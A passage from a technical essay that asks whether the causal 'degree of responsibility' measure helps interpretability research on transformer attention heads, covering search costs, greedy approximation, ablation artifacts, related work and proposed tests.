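When the votes are small whole numbers, dynamic programming avoids most of that work. The program keeps a table that records, for every total from 0 to the margin, the fewest heads whose votes produce that total. It adds the heads one at a time. For a head with vote 8, it compares the entry for 30 with the entry for 22 plus one, keeps the smaller, and does the same for every other total. After the last head, k is the smallest entry in the window of totals that make the tested head pivotal.

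Real votes have many decimal places, but a researcher can round them to the nearest 0.01 logits. With a margin of 5 logits, the table then has 501 entries, and 143 heads require about 72,000 updates, which take a computer a fraction of a second. Each rounded vote is off by at most 0.005 logits, so the total for a contingency of ten heads could be off by up to 0.05. This only matters for heads near the edge of their window, where small changes in the votes could change the exact degree anyway.

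The degree of the head with the largest vote can be computed without a table, by ablating the other heads from the largest vote down until the tested head becomes pivotal. The result is exact because no step can skip the window, which is as wide as the tested head's vote, and no other vote is larger. This head's degree is also the highest of any head, and it determines how many failures the answer can survive. In a voting model, the subset-sum problem therefore affects mainly heads with small votes, and dynamic programming handles most of those.

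### How many runs would an exact search take?

When heads respond to each other, votes measured one at a time no longer predict the effect of removing several heads, so a researcher has to run the network with each set of heads ablated. The table gives the number of sets and the time needed to test them on one prompt, assuming 1,000 runs per second.

| Heads ablated together | Sets in GPT-2 small (144 heads) | Time | Sets in a model with 1,000 heads |
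|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,296 | 10 seconds | 499,500 |
| 3 | 487,344 | 8 minutes | 166,167,000 |
| 4 | 17,178,876 | 4.8 hours | 41,417,124,750 |
| 7 | about 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 7 years | about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ |

One pass through the sets is enough for all heads. If a set flips the answer but no longer does so without head i, the remaining heads are a contingency for i. Testing all sets of up to four heads therefore gives the exact degree of every head whose degree is at least 1/4.

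Chockler and colleagues consider this brute-force approach quite feasible for deciding whether a degree is at least 1/2 or 1/3, and they expect those cases to be the most interesting in practice. That expectation may hold for hardware with one or two spare parts. It seems less likely to hold for language models, because Gao and Gao's figures implied flipping sets of at least seven heads for a margin of 1.3 nats under fixed votes.

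Averaging over a dataset multiplies the computation by the number of prompts, but the prompts can run in parallel.

Freezing later heads at their actual outputs makes the search far larger. Under Definition 3.2, freezing a head doesn't increase k, so testing whether a head has degree 1 may require trying every possible set of later heads to freeze. For a head in the first of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, there are 132 heads in later layers and 2¹³² such sets. In practice, a researcher would have to either let all later heads respond, which corresponds to the model with only on/off switches, or freeze them all and work with direct effects.

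Networks with a simple enough structure would allow a shortcut. For formulas that consist of AND and OR gates and mention each variable only once, Chockler and colleagues give a method that takes time proportional to the formula's size. It works upward from the inputs and records how many changes would flip each gate. For example, an outcome might occur if A and B are both on, or if C is on, or if D is on. When all four are on, flipping "A and B" takes one change and flipping "C or D" takes two. A becomes pivotal after the two changes that switch off C and D, so its degree is 1/3.

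A head's output usually feeds many later components, so it would appear repeatedly in a formula for the network. One can give each occurrence its own variable, but this changes the degree of responsibility. If the outcome is "p and q, or p and r" and all three are on, p has degree 1. After the split, each copy of p has degree 1/2, because the outcome still holds if only one copy is switched off. Chockler and colleagues point out that the split version is more realistic if the copies can fail independently. It would therefore suit experiments that ablate connections between components, like those of Chen and colleagues, better than experiments that ablate whole heads.

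### Greedy search

Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise when there are too many combinations to test. Applied to attention heads, it could work as follows.

1. Ablate each head in turn, and keep ablated the one whose loss lowers the right token's lead the most.
2. Repeat with the remaining heads, adding one head to the set each time, until the answer flips.
3. Restore the heads in the set one at a time. If the answer stays flipped with a head restored, leave that head on.
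4. Stop when restoring any head still in the set would bring back the original answer.

Every head in the final set is pivotal once the others are ablated. If the set has seven heads, k is at most 6 for each, so each has degree at least 1/7. Building a set of seven in GPT-2 small takes 987 runs, plus a few more for the restorations. Under the updated definition, the researcher must also confirm that ablating any one of the 126 smaller sets inside it doesn't flip the answer.

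The search gives only a lower bound on the degree, because it may miss a smaller contingency. Suppose a head has vote 1, the margin is 11 and the other votes are 9, 6, 5, 1 and 1. A greedy search that always adds the largest vote that still fits will choose 9, 1 and 1, giving an estimate of 1/4. But 6 and 5 also add up to 11, so the true degree is 1/3. The search can also miss a cause, so finding no contingency is only weak evidence that a head isn't one. In the earlier example with a margin of 30, it would choose 21 and 8, stop at 29 and find no contingency, although the head has degree 1/4.

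Greedy search is least reliable for the kind of redundancy that motivated the measure. In the toy transformer with two sufficient heads, ablating either head changes nothing, so the first step can't distinguish them from irrelevant heads. If there were 142 irrelevant heads alongside that pair, the search would be no better than guessing. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many ablations at once, would reduce the compute needed for each step but fail in the same way, because the gradient is close to zero where the response is flat. Testing all 10,296 pairs first would find the two heads in seconds. Ranking heads by their direct contribution to the answer could also help, but it would miss a backup head that contributes only when another head is ablated.

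An upper bound on the degree requires an exhaustive search of small sets. If no set of up to three heads flips the answer, no head has a degree above 1/4. Together with a greedy set of seven, this bound places the degree of each of those seven heads between 1/7 and 1/4. A researcher can report this range, but it may be too wide to rank the heads.

### Where researchers have computed it

Chockler and colleagues proposed the measure for model checking, in which a program checks that a system meets its specification in every state the system can reach. They reported no experiments. In 2008 Chockler, Orna Grumberg and Avi Yadgar used the measure in hardware verification to choose which unknown inputs of a circuit to specify next. Their algorithm computed an approximate degree in time proportional to the size of the circuit.

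The clearest exact calculations of responsibility come from databases. In *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) searched a film database for the genres of all films by directors named Burton and found "Musical" among them, which is surprising for Tim Burton. They treated each film and director record as a possible cause of this answer, with k as the number of other records that must be deleted before that record becomes pivotal.

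The record for *Sweeney Todd*, Tim Burton's only musical, has degree 1/3 because it becomes pivotal once someone deletes the records of two other directors, David and Humphrey Burton. The record for *Manon Lescaut*, one of Humphrey Burton's three musicals, has degree 1/5 because it becomes pivotal only after someone deletes four records, those of the other two directors and of his other two musicals. All three directors' records have degree 1/3, so a reader can see from the top of the ranking that the query mixed up three people.

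Meliou and colleagues prove that the degree of responsibility can be computed exactly and quickly for some types of query, by reducing the problem to finding the maximum flow through a network of pipes. For other types, the problem is NP-hard. *Query-Answer Causality in Databases* (2015) shows that computing the degree for unions of such queries is FP^NP[log n]-complete, as it is for two-valued models.

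Some approximation methods also come with guarantees. *A Unified Approach for Resilience and Causal Responsibility with Integer Linear Programming* (2022) writes the search as an optimization problem with a yes-or-no variable for each record. It then allows fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve, and rounds the result. The rounded answer is within a factor of m of the best one, where m is the number of conditions in the query that a record has to match.

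The optimization problem is easy to write down for heads with fixed votes: choose as few heads as possible so that their votes fall in the window. The guarantee doesn't carry over, because it relies on each answer coming from only a few records, and dozens of heads may support one prediction. Databases are also easier because deleting a record can never create an answer to a query of this type, whereas ablating a head can restore an answer that other ablations had removed.

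The closest application of the measure to neural networks is Chockler's work on image classifiers. DeepCover, a tool she developed with Daniel Kroening and Youcheng Sun, and its successor ReX search for the parts of an image that led to a classifier's label. Computing an exact degree for every pixel would be infeasible, so the tools divide the image into a few regions, mask combinations of them and estimate each region's degree. They then subdivide the most responsible regions and combine the results from many random divisions. Because the tools measure the responsibility of pixels, they can show that a label depended on an animal's head, for example, but not which parts of the network recognized it.

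The theoretical results for internal components are discouraging. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2024) studied the complexity of circuit discovery in simple feed-forward networks. Their tasks included finding a small flipping set, that is, a small set of neurons whose removal changes the network's answer. They proved that many such tasks are intractable, and that many remain so even if an approximate solution is enough. Versions that don't require the smallest possible circuit do have fast algorithms. These are again worst-case results, and a trained network may be easier than the worst case.

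### Damage from joint ablation

Even a perfect search would count every change in the network's answer, whatever the cause. With many heads removed, later layers receive inputs unlike any they received in training, and the answer may change because the model no longer works. Mean ablation doesn't prevent this, since replacing the outputs of forty heads with their means creates a combination that may not resemble anything the network produces.

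Taking a minimum makes the problem worse, because the degree of responsibility then depends on the single most favorable set. Each head in GPT-2 small belongs to 477,191 sets of four. If only one set in 100,000 flipped the answer through general damage, each head would belong to about five such sets on average, and an exhaustive search would give nearly every head a degree of at least 1/4. A Shapley or Banzhaf value would hardly change, because it averages over so many sets that five accidental flips have little effect. A larger search is more likely to find an accidental flip, so a greedy search, which tests far fewer sets, is less prone to this error.

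Evidence suggests that moderate joint ablations don't always cause such damage. Removing 20 random components had almost no effect in Gao and Gao's experiments or in Ghorbani and Zou's, so the number of missing parts wasn't the main reason for the losses they reported. However, these controls measured average performance, which can hide rare flips on single prompts. They are also weak evidence about larger sets. A search for contingencies could reasonably stop once the network no longer works, as Ghorbani and Zou's sampling did.

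Researchers could run the same kind of control for each value of k. For a flipping set of seven heads, they would ablate several thousand random sets of seven heads from the same layers and count how many flip the answer. A contingency would be more convincing if it also worked under a second baseline or on a reworded prompt, since an accidental flip is unlikely to recur.

Another approach is to exclude contingencies that leave the network in too strange a state. Halpern and Pearl's restriction to allowable settings already permits this, and it requires the settings to be acceptable both with the tested head intact and with it changed. For a network, a researcher might require that the residual stream stay within its usual range in both runs, or that the model still predict unrelated text about as well as before. Excluding contingencies never lowers k, so a stricter cutoff gives the same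 or a lower degree. Researchers also have to report the cutoff, and a strict one could wrongly give degree 0 to a head with many real substitutes.

Resampling is a partial remedy. If all the replacement outputs come from one other prompt, rather than from a different text for each head, they have occurred together before. The mixture of original and replacement outputs can still be unnatural, particularly if the two prompts have little in common.

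None of these checks reveals the true k, so it's hard to know how well they work on a trained language model. Mueller proposes developing methods first on toy networks built to contain known cases of overdetermination and preemption. In such a network, a researcher would know each head's degree in advance and could measure how often a search gives the wrong degree.

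## Does the measure track anything interpretability researchers care about?

Even a search that made no mistakes would be worth running only if researchers could use its results. They might want to find components that single ablation misses, predict how many heads they can remove before a behavior fails, rank heads by how much they contribute, distinguish voters from backups, or determine what a head computes. The degree of responsibility serves some of these aims better than others, and each aim has rival methods.

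### Uses inside neural networks

Nobody appears to have published degrees of responsibility for attention heads, although a study that used other terms would be easy to miss. Most uses of the measure in machine learning concern inputs. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) uses Chockler and Halpern's formula, 1/(k+1), to explain how a network classifies an image, and *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches* (2025) uses the degree to assess tools that identify important inputs. *What caused what?* (2017) mentions image classifiers' errors as something a quantitative theory of causation should explain, but develops a different measure.

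The closest application is to the filters of image classifiers. Debbi (2021), in *Causal Explanation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, weights filters by responsibility and blame, then projects the weights onto the image to show which parts mattered. Debbi also prunes the less important filters.

A later definition drops contingencies, the part of the theory that deals with redundancy. Debbi (2024), in *CausAdv*, calls a filter an actual cause if removing it lowers the probability of the predicted class while every other filter stays intact, and scores the filter by the size of the drop. This score is an ablation effect, so two filters that were each sufficient to produce that probability would both score zero.

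Debbi begins with the image in each class that the network classifies most confidently, and small scores are especially likely on such images. If the class leads its only rival by 6 logits, removing a filter that contributes 1 logit to that lead lowers the class's probability from 0.998 to 0.993. If the lead is only 1 logit, the same removal lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.50.

### Finding what single ablation misses

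This aim is the reason to consider the measure. In the toy transformer with two sufficient heads, each head has an ablation effect of 0 and a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

Interpretability researchers already use contingencies to find components that they would miss by removing one at a time. When Kevin Wang and colleagues tested whether their 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small was minimal, they counted a head as part of the circuit if removing it made a large difference after some set of the circuit's other heads had been removed, even if removing it alone did not. This is close to part (a) of AC2, but the test requires only that such a set exist. The degree of responsibility also depends on how small the set can be, which isn't needed to find missed components.

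Researchers can also find redundant heads without searching for flipping sets. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) attached an adjustable gate to every head of a language model. A gate at 1 leaves the head's output unchanged, a gate at 0 removes it, and values in between shrink it. They froze the model and adjusted the gates to optimize its predictions on a task. Starting from those gate values, they continued the adjustment twice, once with slight pressure to open the gates and once with slight pressure to close them.

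A head is facilitating if its gate stays open even under pressure to close, interfering if its gate stays shut even under pressure to open, and irrelevant if its gate follows the pressure. As expected, performance fell when Nam and colleagues removed the highest-scoring facilitating heads, rose when they removed the highest-scoring interfering heads, and barely changed when they removed the highest-scoring irrelevant heads.

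A redundant head can look irrelevant in a single fit, because the pressure to close gates may remove one of two substitutes and keep the other. Nam and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with ten random seeds on three kinds of task for each of four Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion parameters). The table gives the range across the four models.

| Task | Heads facilitating in all ten fits | Heads facilitating in at least one fit |
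|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

They conclude that the models contain several sufficient sub-circuits with little overlap. This is the most direct evidence here that a circuit for a task need not be unique. Some of the variation could come from noise in the fitting, though, and the share of heads that appear in at least one fit can only grow with more seeds.

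If the conclusion is right, it has consequences for the degree of responsibility. Suppose that adding a head never stops the model from producing the answer, and call a set of heads sufficient if it produces the answer with all the others removed. Removing a set of heads then flips the answer exactly when the set includes at least one head from every sufficient set. If any sufficient set is left intact, the model still produces the answer; otherwise, the remaining heads are not enough.

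A head that belongs to every sufficient set is pivotal, meaning that removing it alone flips the answer, so it has degree 1. If there are d sufficient sets, no two of which share a head, flipping the answer takes at least d removals, so no head has a degree above 1/d. For example, if the sufficient sets are {A, B} and {C, D}, each head has degree 1/2. If they are {A, B} and {A, C}, head A has degree 1, while B and C each have degree 1/2.

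Repeated gating could even reproduce the measure's main advantage over the Shapley value. Suppose five heads have equal votes, the outcome needs q of them, and each fit keeps a random smallest sufficient set. Each head then appears in q/5 of the fits. That share rises from 1/5, when any one head is enough, to 1, when all five are needed, and the degree also rises from 1/5 to 1. But real fits may not choose at random. If one of two substitutes works slightly better, every fit may keep that one and miss the other.

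Researchers could make a direct comparison in GPT-2 small, where testing every pair of heads on a prompt takes little compute. They could list the pairs that flip an answer together but not separately, then count how many of those heads are labeled facilitating by repeated gating and how many have a noticeable effect individually. If few heads fall into neither group, the degree of responsibility isn't needed to find redundant heads.

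### Predicting when a behavior fails

Among heads that only vote, the highest degree on a prompt shows the fewest removals that can flip the answer. A researcher pruning a network can also use the degree as a warning that the answer is close to flipping. If eleven heads each have a vote of 1 and the answer needs six, each head starts with degree 1/6. As the researcher removes heads one by one, the degree of those that remain rises to 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, and the next removal flips the answer. The ablation effect stays at 1 logit throughout. But the margin, which falls from 5 to 0 over the same removals, gives the same warning and takes much less work to compute.

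A low degree is also a poor reason to remove several heads at once. All eleven heads start with a low degree, but removing any six flips the answer. Removing heads with degree 0 is safer. If they all either contribute nothing to the outcome or oppose it with fixed votes, a researcher can remove all of them without flipping the answer, though only on the prompt where they had degree 0.

The degree of responsibility also isn't the number that pruning or editing needs. Someone pruning a network wants the largest set of heads that can be removed without harm, while the highest degree depends on the size of the smallest set whose removal does harm. Someone editing a network to disable a behavior does want a small set of heads that flips the output, but that set has to work on most prompts and leave other abilities intact.

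The number of filters that must be removed to change an image classifier's answer can vary between images. For each of ten classes, *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) took 100 correctly classified test images and zeroed together the eight filters that its retrieval method linked most closely to the class. Accuracy fell from 100% to 61.7%, compared with a drop of 3.6 points for eight random filters. Removing the eight chosen filters was therefore enough to change the answer on only about 38% of the images. For deer, the chosen filters lowered accuracy by only 4.7 points more than random ones did. Calculating the number of removals needed for each image could explain this variation better than a class average.

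Someone editing a network can also find a set of components whose removal disables it, even without knowing their degrees of responsibility. Ghorbani and Zou did this in Inception-v3 by choosing the components with the highest Shapley values, although this doesn't show that the set is the smallest possible.

Collateral damage is easier to control with gates than with a count. Nam and colleagues fitted gates to stop a model from inferring a task from examples while preserving its ability to follow written instructions, and then did the reverse. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was turning singular words into plurals, the gates that targeted instructions lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0% and accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%. The gates that targeted examples lowered accuracy with examples from 98% to 0%, but they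 also lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. The degree of responsibility doesn't measure this kind of damage because it is defined for a single outcome.

To test whether the degree helps, researchers could estimate it on some prompts, use it to predict how many removals will flip the answer on others, and compare those predictions with those of a simpler rule that adds up the largest ablation effects until they exceed the margin. The degree's predictions would have to be enough of an improvement to justify the computation the search requires.

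### Ranking heads by how much work they do

Researchers usually describe how much a head contributes as a share of some quantity. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), for example, examines the competition that Ortu and colleagues studied between a true word and a false one in the prompt. It reports that two heads provide 33% and 37% of the network's total contribution in favor of the true word.

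The degree of responsibility can't reproduce figures like these. In the earlier example with a threshold of 5, all five heads had a degree of 1/2, although their votes ranged from 1 to 4.

Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, argue that responsibility gives a poor importance score for a single filter because it counts causes and ignores how much the outcome changes. They propose a pair of Shapley values instead. One uses the fraction of the predicted class's probability that is lost when a set of filters is removed (necessity), and the other uses the fraction that remains when only that set is kept (sufficiency).

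The necessity and sufficiency scores do distinguish the dry forest from the wet one, because Xuan and colleagues test each filter alone before applying the Shapley formula and give zero to those with little necessity or sufficiency. Without that test, the formula would give each cause 1/2 on both scores in both forests. In the dry forest, neither cause is necessary alone, so the necessity scores are 0 and the sufficiency scores are 1/2. In the wet forest, neither is sufficient alone, so the scores are reversed. A single ablation and a single restoration are therefore enough to tell the two forests apart.

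One could defend the degree by defining "work" as how close a head came to deciding the answer, but most readers would expect the word to mean something else. On a single prompt, the degree could improve on a ranking by ablation effect only where heads interact. A fair test would therefore use groups of heads whose joint effect differs greatly from the sum of their separate effects. It would rank the heads by degree, Shapley value and ablation effect, and check which ranking best predicts the damage from removing new combinations of heads.

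### Telling voting from backup

Neither Definition 3.2 nor the model with only on/off switches can distinguish all three arrangements alone, but comparing their results can, at least in these small models. Two voters that are each sufficient have degree 1/2 in both. A primary head and its silent backup have degrees 1 and 0 under Definition 3.2, but 1/2 each with only switches. In the erasure example, one degree falls from 1 under Definition 3.2 to 0 with only switches, and no other degree rises.

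Rushing and Nanda's breakdown of self-repair gives the same information more directly, because it also shows which component responded and by how much, even when the response is too weak to change the model's answer.

The gating results suggest that many heads depend on one another, although they don't show how. On the syntax task, 72.1% of the heads in the smallest Llama model were facilitating in at least one fit and 57.2% were interfering in at least one. These shares add up to 129.3%, so at least 29.3% of the heads had both labels. For the other three models, this minimum is between 19.2% and 28.9%. Nam and colleagues infer that a head can help or hinder depending on which others are active.

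A head with a fixed vote could not change labels if the task were a single prompt with two possible answers. It can on a whole dataset, because the head may help on some prompts and hurt on others, and removing other heads changes which prompts most influence the average. The changing labels are therefore only weak evidence against fixed votes, and they don't identify any head as a backup.

Toy networks would allow a clean test, as Mueller's proposal suggests. Researchers could build some with parallel voters, some with silent backups and some with erasure. They could then hide the designs and test whether the arrangement can be identified from the two degrees as reliably as from the changes in contribution. They could then repeat the comparison on the name movers and backup name movers of GPT-2 small.

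### Saying what a head computes

A degree of 1/3 doesn't show what a head does. The head could be copying names, tracking grammar or suppressing repetition. Ablation effects and Shapley values don't show this either. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their gates also identify heads without explaining what those heads compute.

Explanations of what a component does come from evidence other than its degree of responsibility. For the Sudoku transformer, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* first used attention maps to find heads that read from particular rows, columns or boxes. It then projected each head's output onto the logits, which showed that the head lowered the logits of digits already present in its region and raised those of absent digits. It ran the ablations last, as a check. The prediction about which digits would change supports the explanation, and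 the head's degree of responsibility wouldn't have supplied that prediction.

Degrees could still help researchers choose prompts. If a head is pivotal on some prompts and has degree 0 on similar ones, the differences between the prompts may suggest what the head responds to. An ordinary ablation already shows where a head is pivotal, though, so the degree adds information only on prompts where other heads compensate when the head is ablated.

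There is some evidence that methods for finding important heads and methods for explaining them pick out the same heads. Nam and colleagues found that heads which earlier methods link to specific functions, such as retrieving the right word in patterns of the form ABA, had significantly higher facilitation scores than other heads, taking each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits. But the earlier methods identified those functions using pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, chosen to test a hypothesis about the function.

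Researchers could test the degree's value by choosing two sets of prompts on which a head matters, one using the head's degree and the other using its ablation effect. Two groups would each study one set, write down what they think the head does, and predict its effect on new prompts. If the group that studied the prompts chosen by degree made better predictions, the measure would have helped explain the head.

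### Do human judgments support the measure?

Psychologists have tested the measure more thoroughly than interpretability researchers have, but on people judging other members of a group. In an experiment published in 2010 by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado, participants played a game with three computer players in which everyone counted triangles in complicated diagrams. The experiment had three conditions, each with a different rule for combining the answers into a group result. After each round, the participants rated how responsible each player was for the result.

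The ratings depended on the rule as well as on the players' answers. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the ratings better than a simple counterfactual model, which considers only whether the result would have changed if one player had acted differently. This is a success for the measure, because people assigned some responsibility to players who weren't pivotal.

The measure still needed a supplement. In 2013 Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Ro'i Zultan proposed that people combine how close someone came to being pivotal with that person's criticality, meaning how important the person seemed before anyone acted. A player whose success the team needs is more critical than one of several players whose individual success would be enough. A new experiment that varied both factors supported their model.

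These experiments are evidence about what people mean by responsibility. Interpretability researchers need to know what happens after an intervention, and a measure could match every human rating without predicting the effect of any ablation. The groups in the experiments also resembled voters more than backup heads, because the players answered separately and a known rule combined their answers.

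The findings do suggest that someone who reads that a head has responsibility 1/2 may assume the figure also reflects how important the head is to the task in general. A rough equivalent of criticality in a network is how often the task needs the head across many prompts. A researcher who wants to convey both responsibility and criticality should report them separately, because 1/(k+1) on one prompt doesn't measure criticality.

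### Partners or margin?

The best argument for the degree is that k provides information that effect sizes leave out. A head with an ablation effect near zero could be irrelevant or have a perfect substitute. A degree of 1/2 shows that the head is relevant and that removing one other component is enough to reveal its effect.

However, k can differ from the number of redundant partners. In the unanimous election, each voter has ten partners, but k is 5. The two numbers are equal when any one head in a group would be enough, as with a primary head and its backups in the model with only switches.

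Among voting heads, k mostly reflects the margin. The same heads usually get lower degrees on prompts that are easier for the model, where the margin is larger, perhaps because of an unrelated MLP layer. A difference between two heads' average degrees could therefore come from how easy their prompts were.

An answer with a larger margin can survive the loss of more heads, so the margin arguably captures part of redundancy. This redundancy belongs to the answer, and the margin already measures it without further computation. The count adds information only if it differs from what the votes and the margin predict.

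A researcher could test the whole disagreement by calculating the degrees in two ways on each prompt. The first is to measure every head's ablation effect, treat the effects as votes and apply the voting formula. The second is to search exhaustively over sets of up to three heads, which finds the true degrees of 1/3 and above. The search is useful only where its results differ from the formula's, because a difference means that the heads interact in a way that single ablations missed.

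Existing results suggest that both kinds of case occur. Summed contributions closely matched the margin in Gao and Gao's model, which supports the margin objection, but a group of heads that opposed the most recent label probably had a larger effect jointly than separately. Nobody has measured how often such interactions change a degree. If they rarely do, the objection is right for most heads, and the defense applies to a small group worth studying individually.

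### Reporting the sets

For those heads, the most useful result of a search may be the sets it finds. Suppose ablating head A flips 2% of a model's answers, ablating head B flips 3%, and ablating both flips 41%. Reporting these figures shows which heads are partners and how often one compensates for the loss of the other, and other researchers can repeat the ablations to check. A second laboratory told only that A and B have an average degree near 1/5 wouldn't know which heads to remove together.

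Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, apply this approach to input features. Their program returns every minimal cause of a prediction under Halpern's modified definition, each with its smallest contingency. They argue that reporting only one cause can hide other, independent reasons for the prediction. For example, income and high expenses might each be a cause of a network classifying a loan applicant as high risk. In their experiments, 68.7% of cases had more than one minimal cause.

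The program could guarantee complete lists of causes for causal models with up to 28 variables. Each variable can belong to the cause, stay frozen or respond normally, which gives 3²⁸, or about 2.3 × 10¹³, combinations. For 144 attention heads, there are about 5 × 10⁶⁸. The program avoids checking combinations one by one by calculating limits on the network's output for whole groups of them and discarding any group that can't change the prediction. A researcher can also cap the size of the causes and still get a complete list up to that size. However, the networks tested were much simpler than transformers, so the calculated limits might be too loose to discard many combinations in a language model.

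Strobel and colleagues' case study of the US food assistance program also shows that a list of causes can be misleading. When they ignored the influence of some features on others, the median number of reported causes more than doubled, and 14.9% of the causes were spurious according to their causal model. A list of attention heads could be wrong in a similar way if it were compiled without accounting for how later heads respond to earlier ones.

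If the tester may freeze heads, each entry should also include the frozen heads. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that Halpern's modified definition requires the cause to be minimal but not its contingency, which can itself be another cause of the same outcome. They propose requiring the cause and its contingency to be minimal together, which would keep unnecessary heads off the list.

Listing minimal flipping sets is unwieldy for ordinary voting. Eleven equal heads with a threshold of six have 462 such sets, which together show only that removing any six heads is enough. The votes and the margin give the same information in two numbers. A researcher could therefore report the votes and the margin for heads whose joint effects match the sum of their single effects, and list flipping sets only for the rest.
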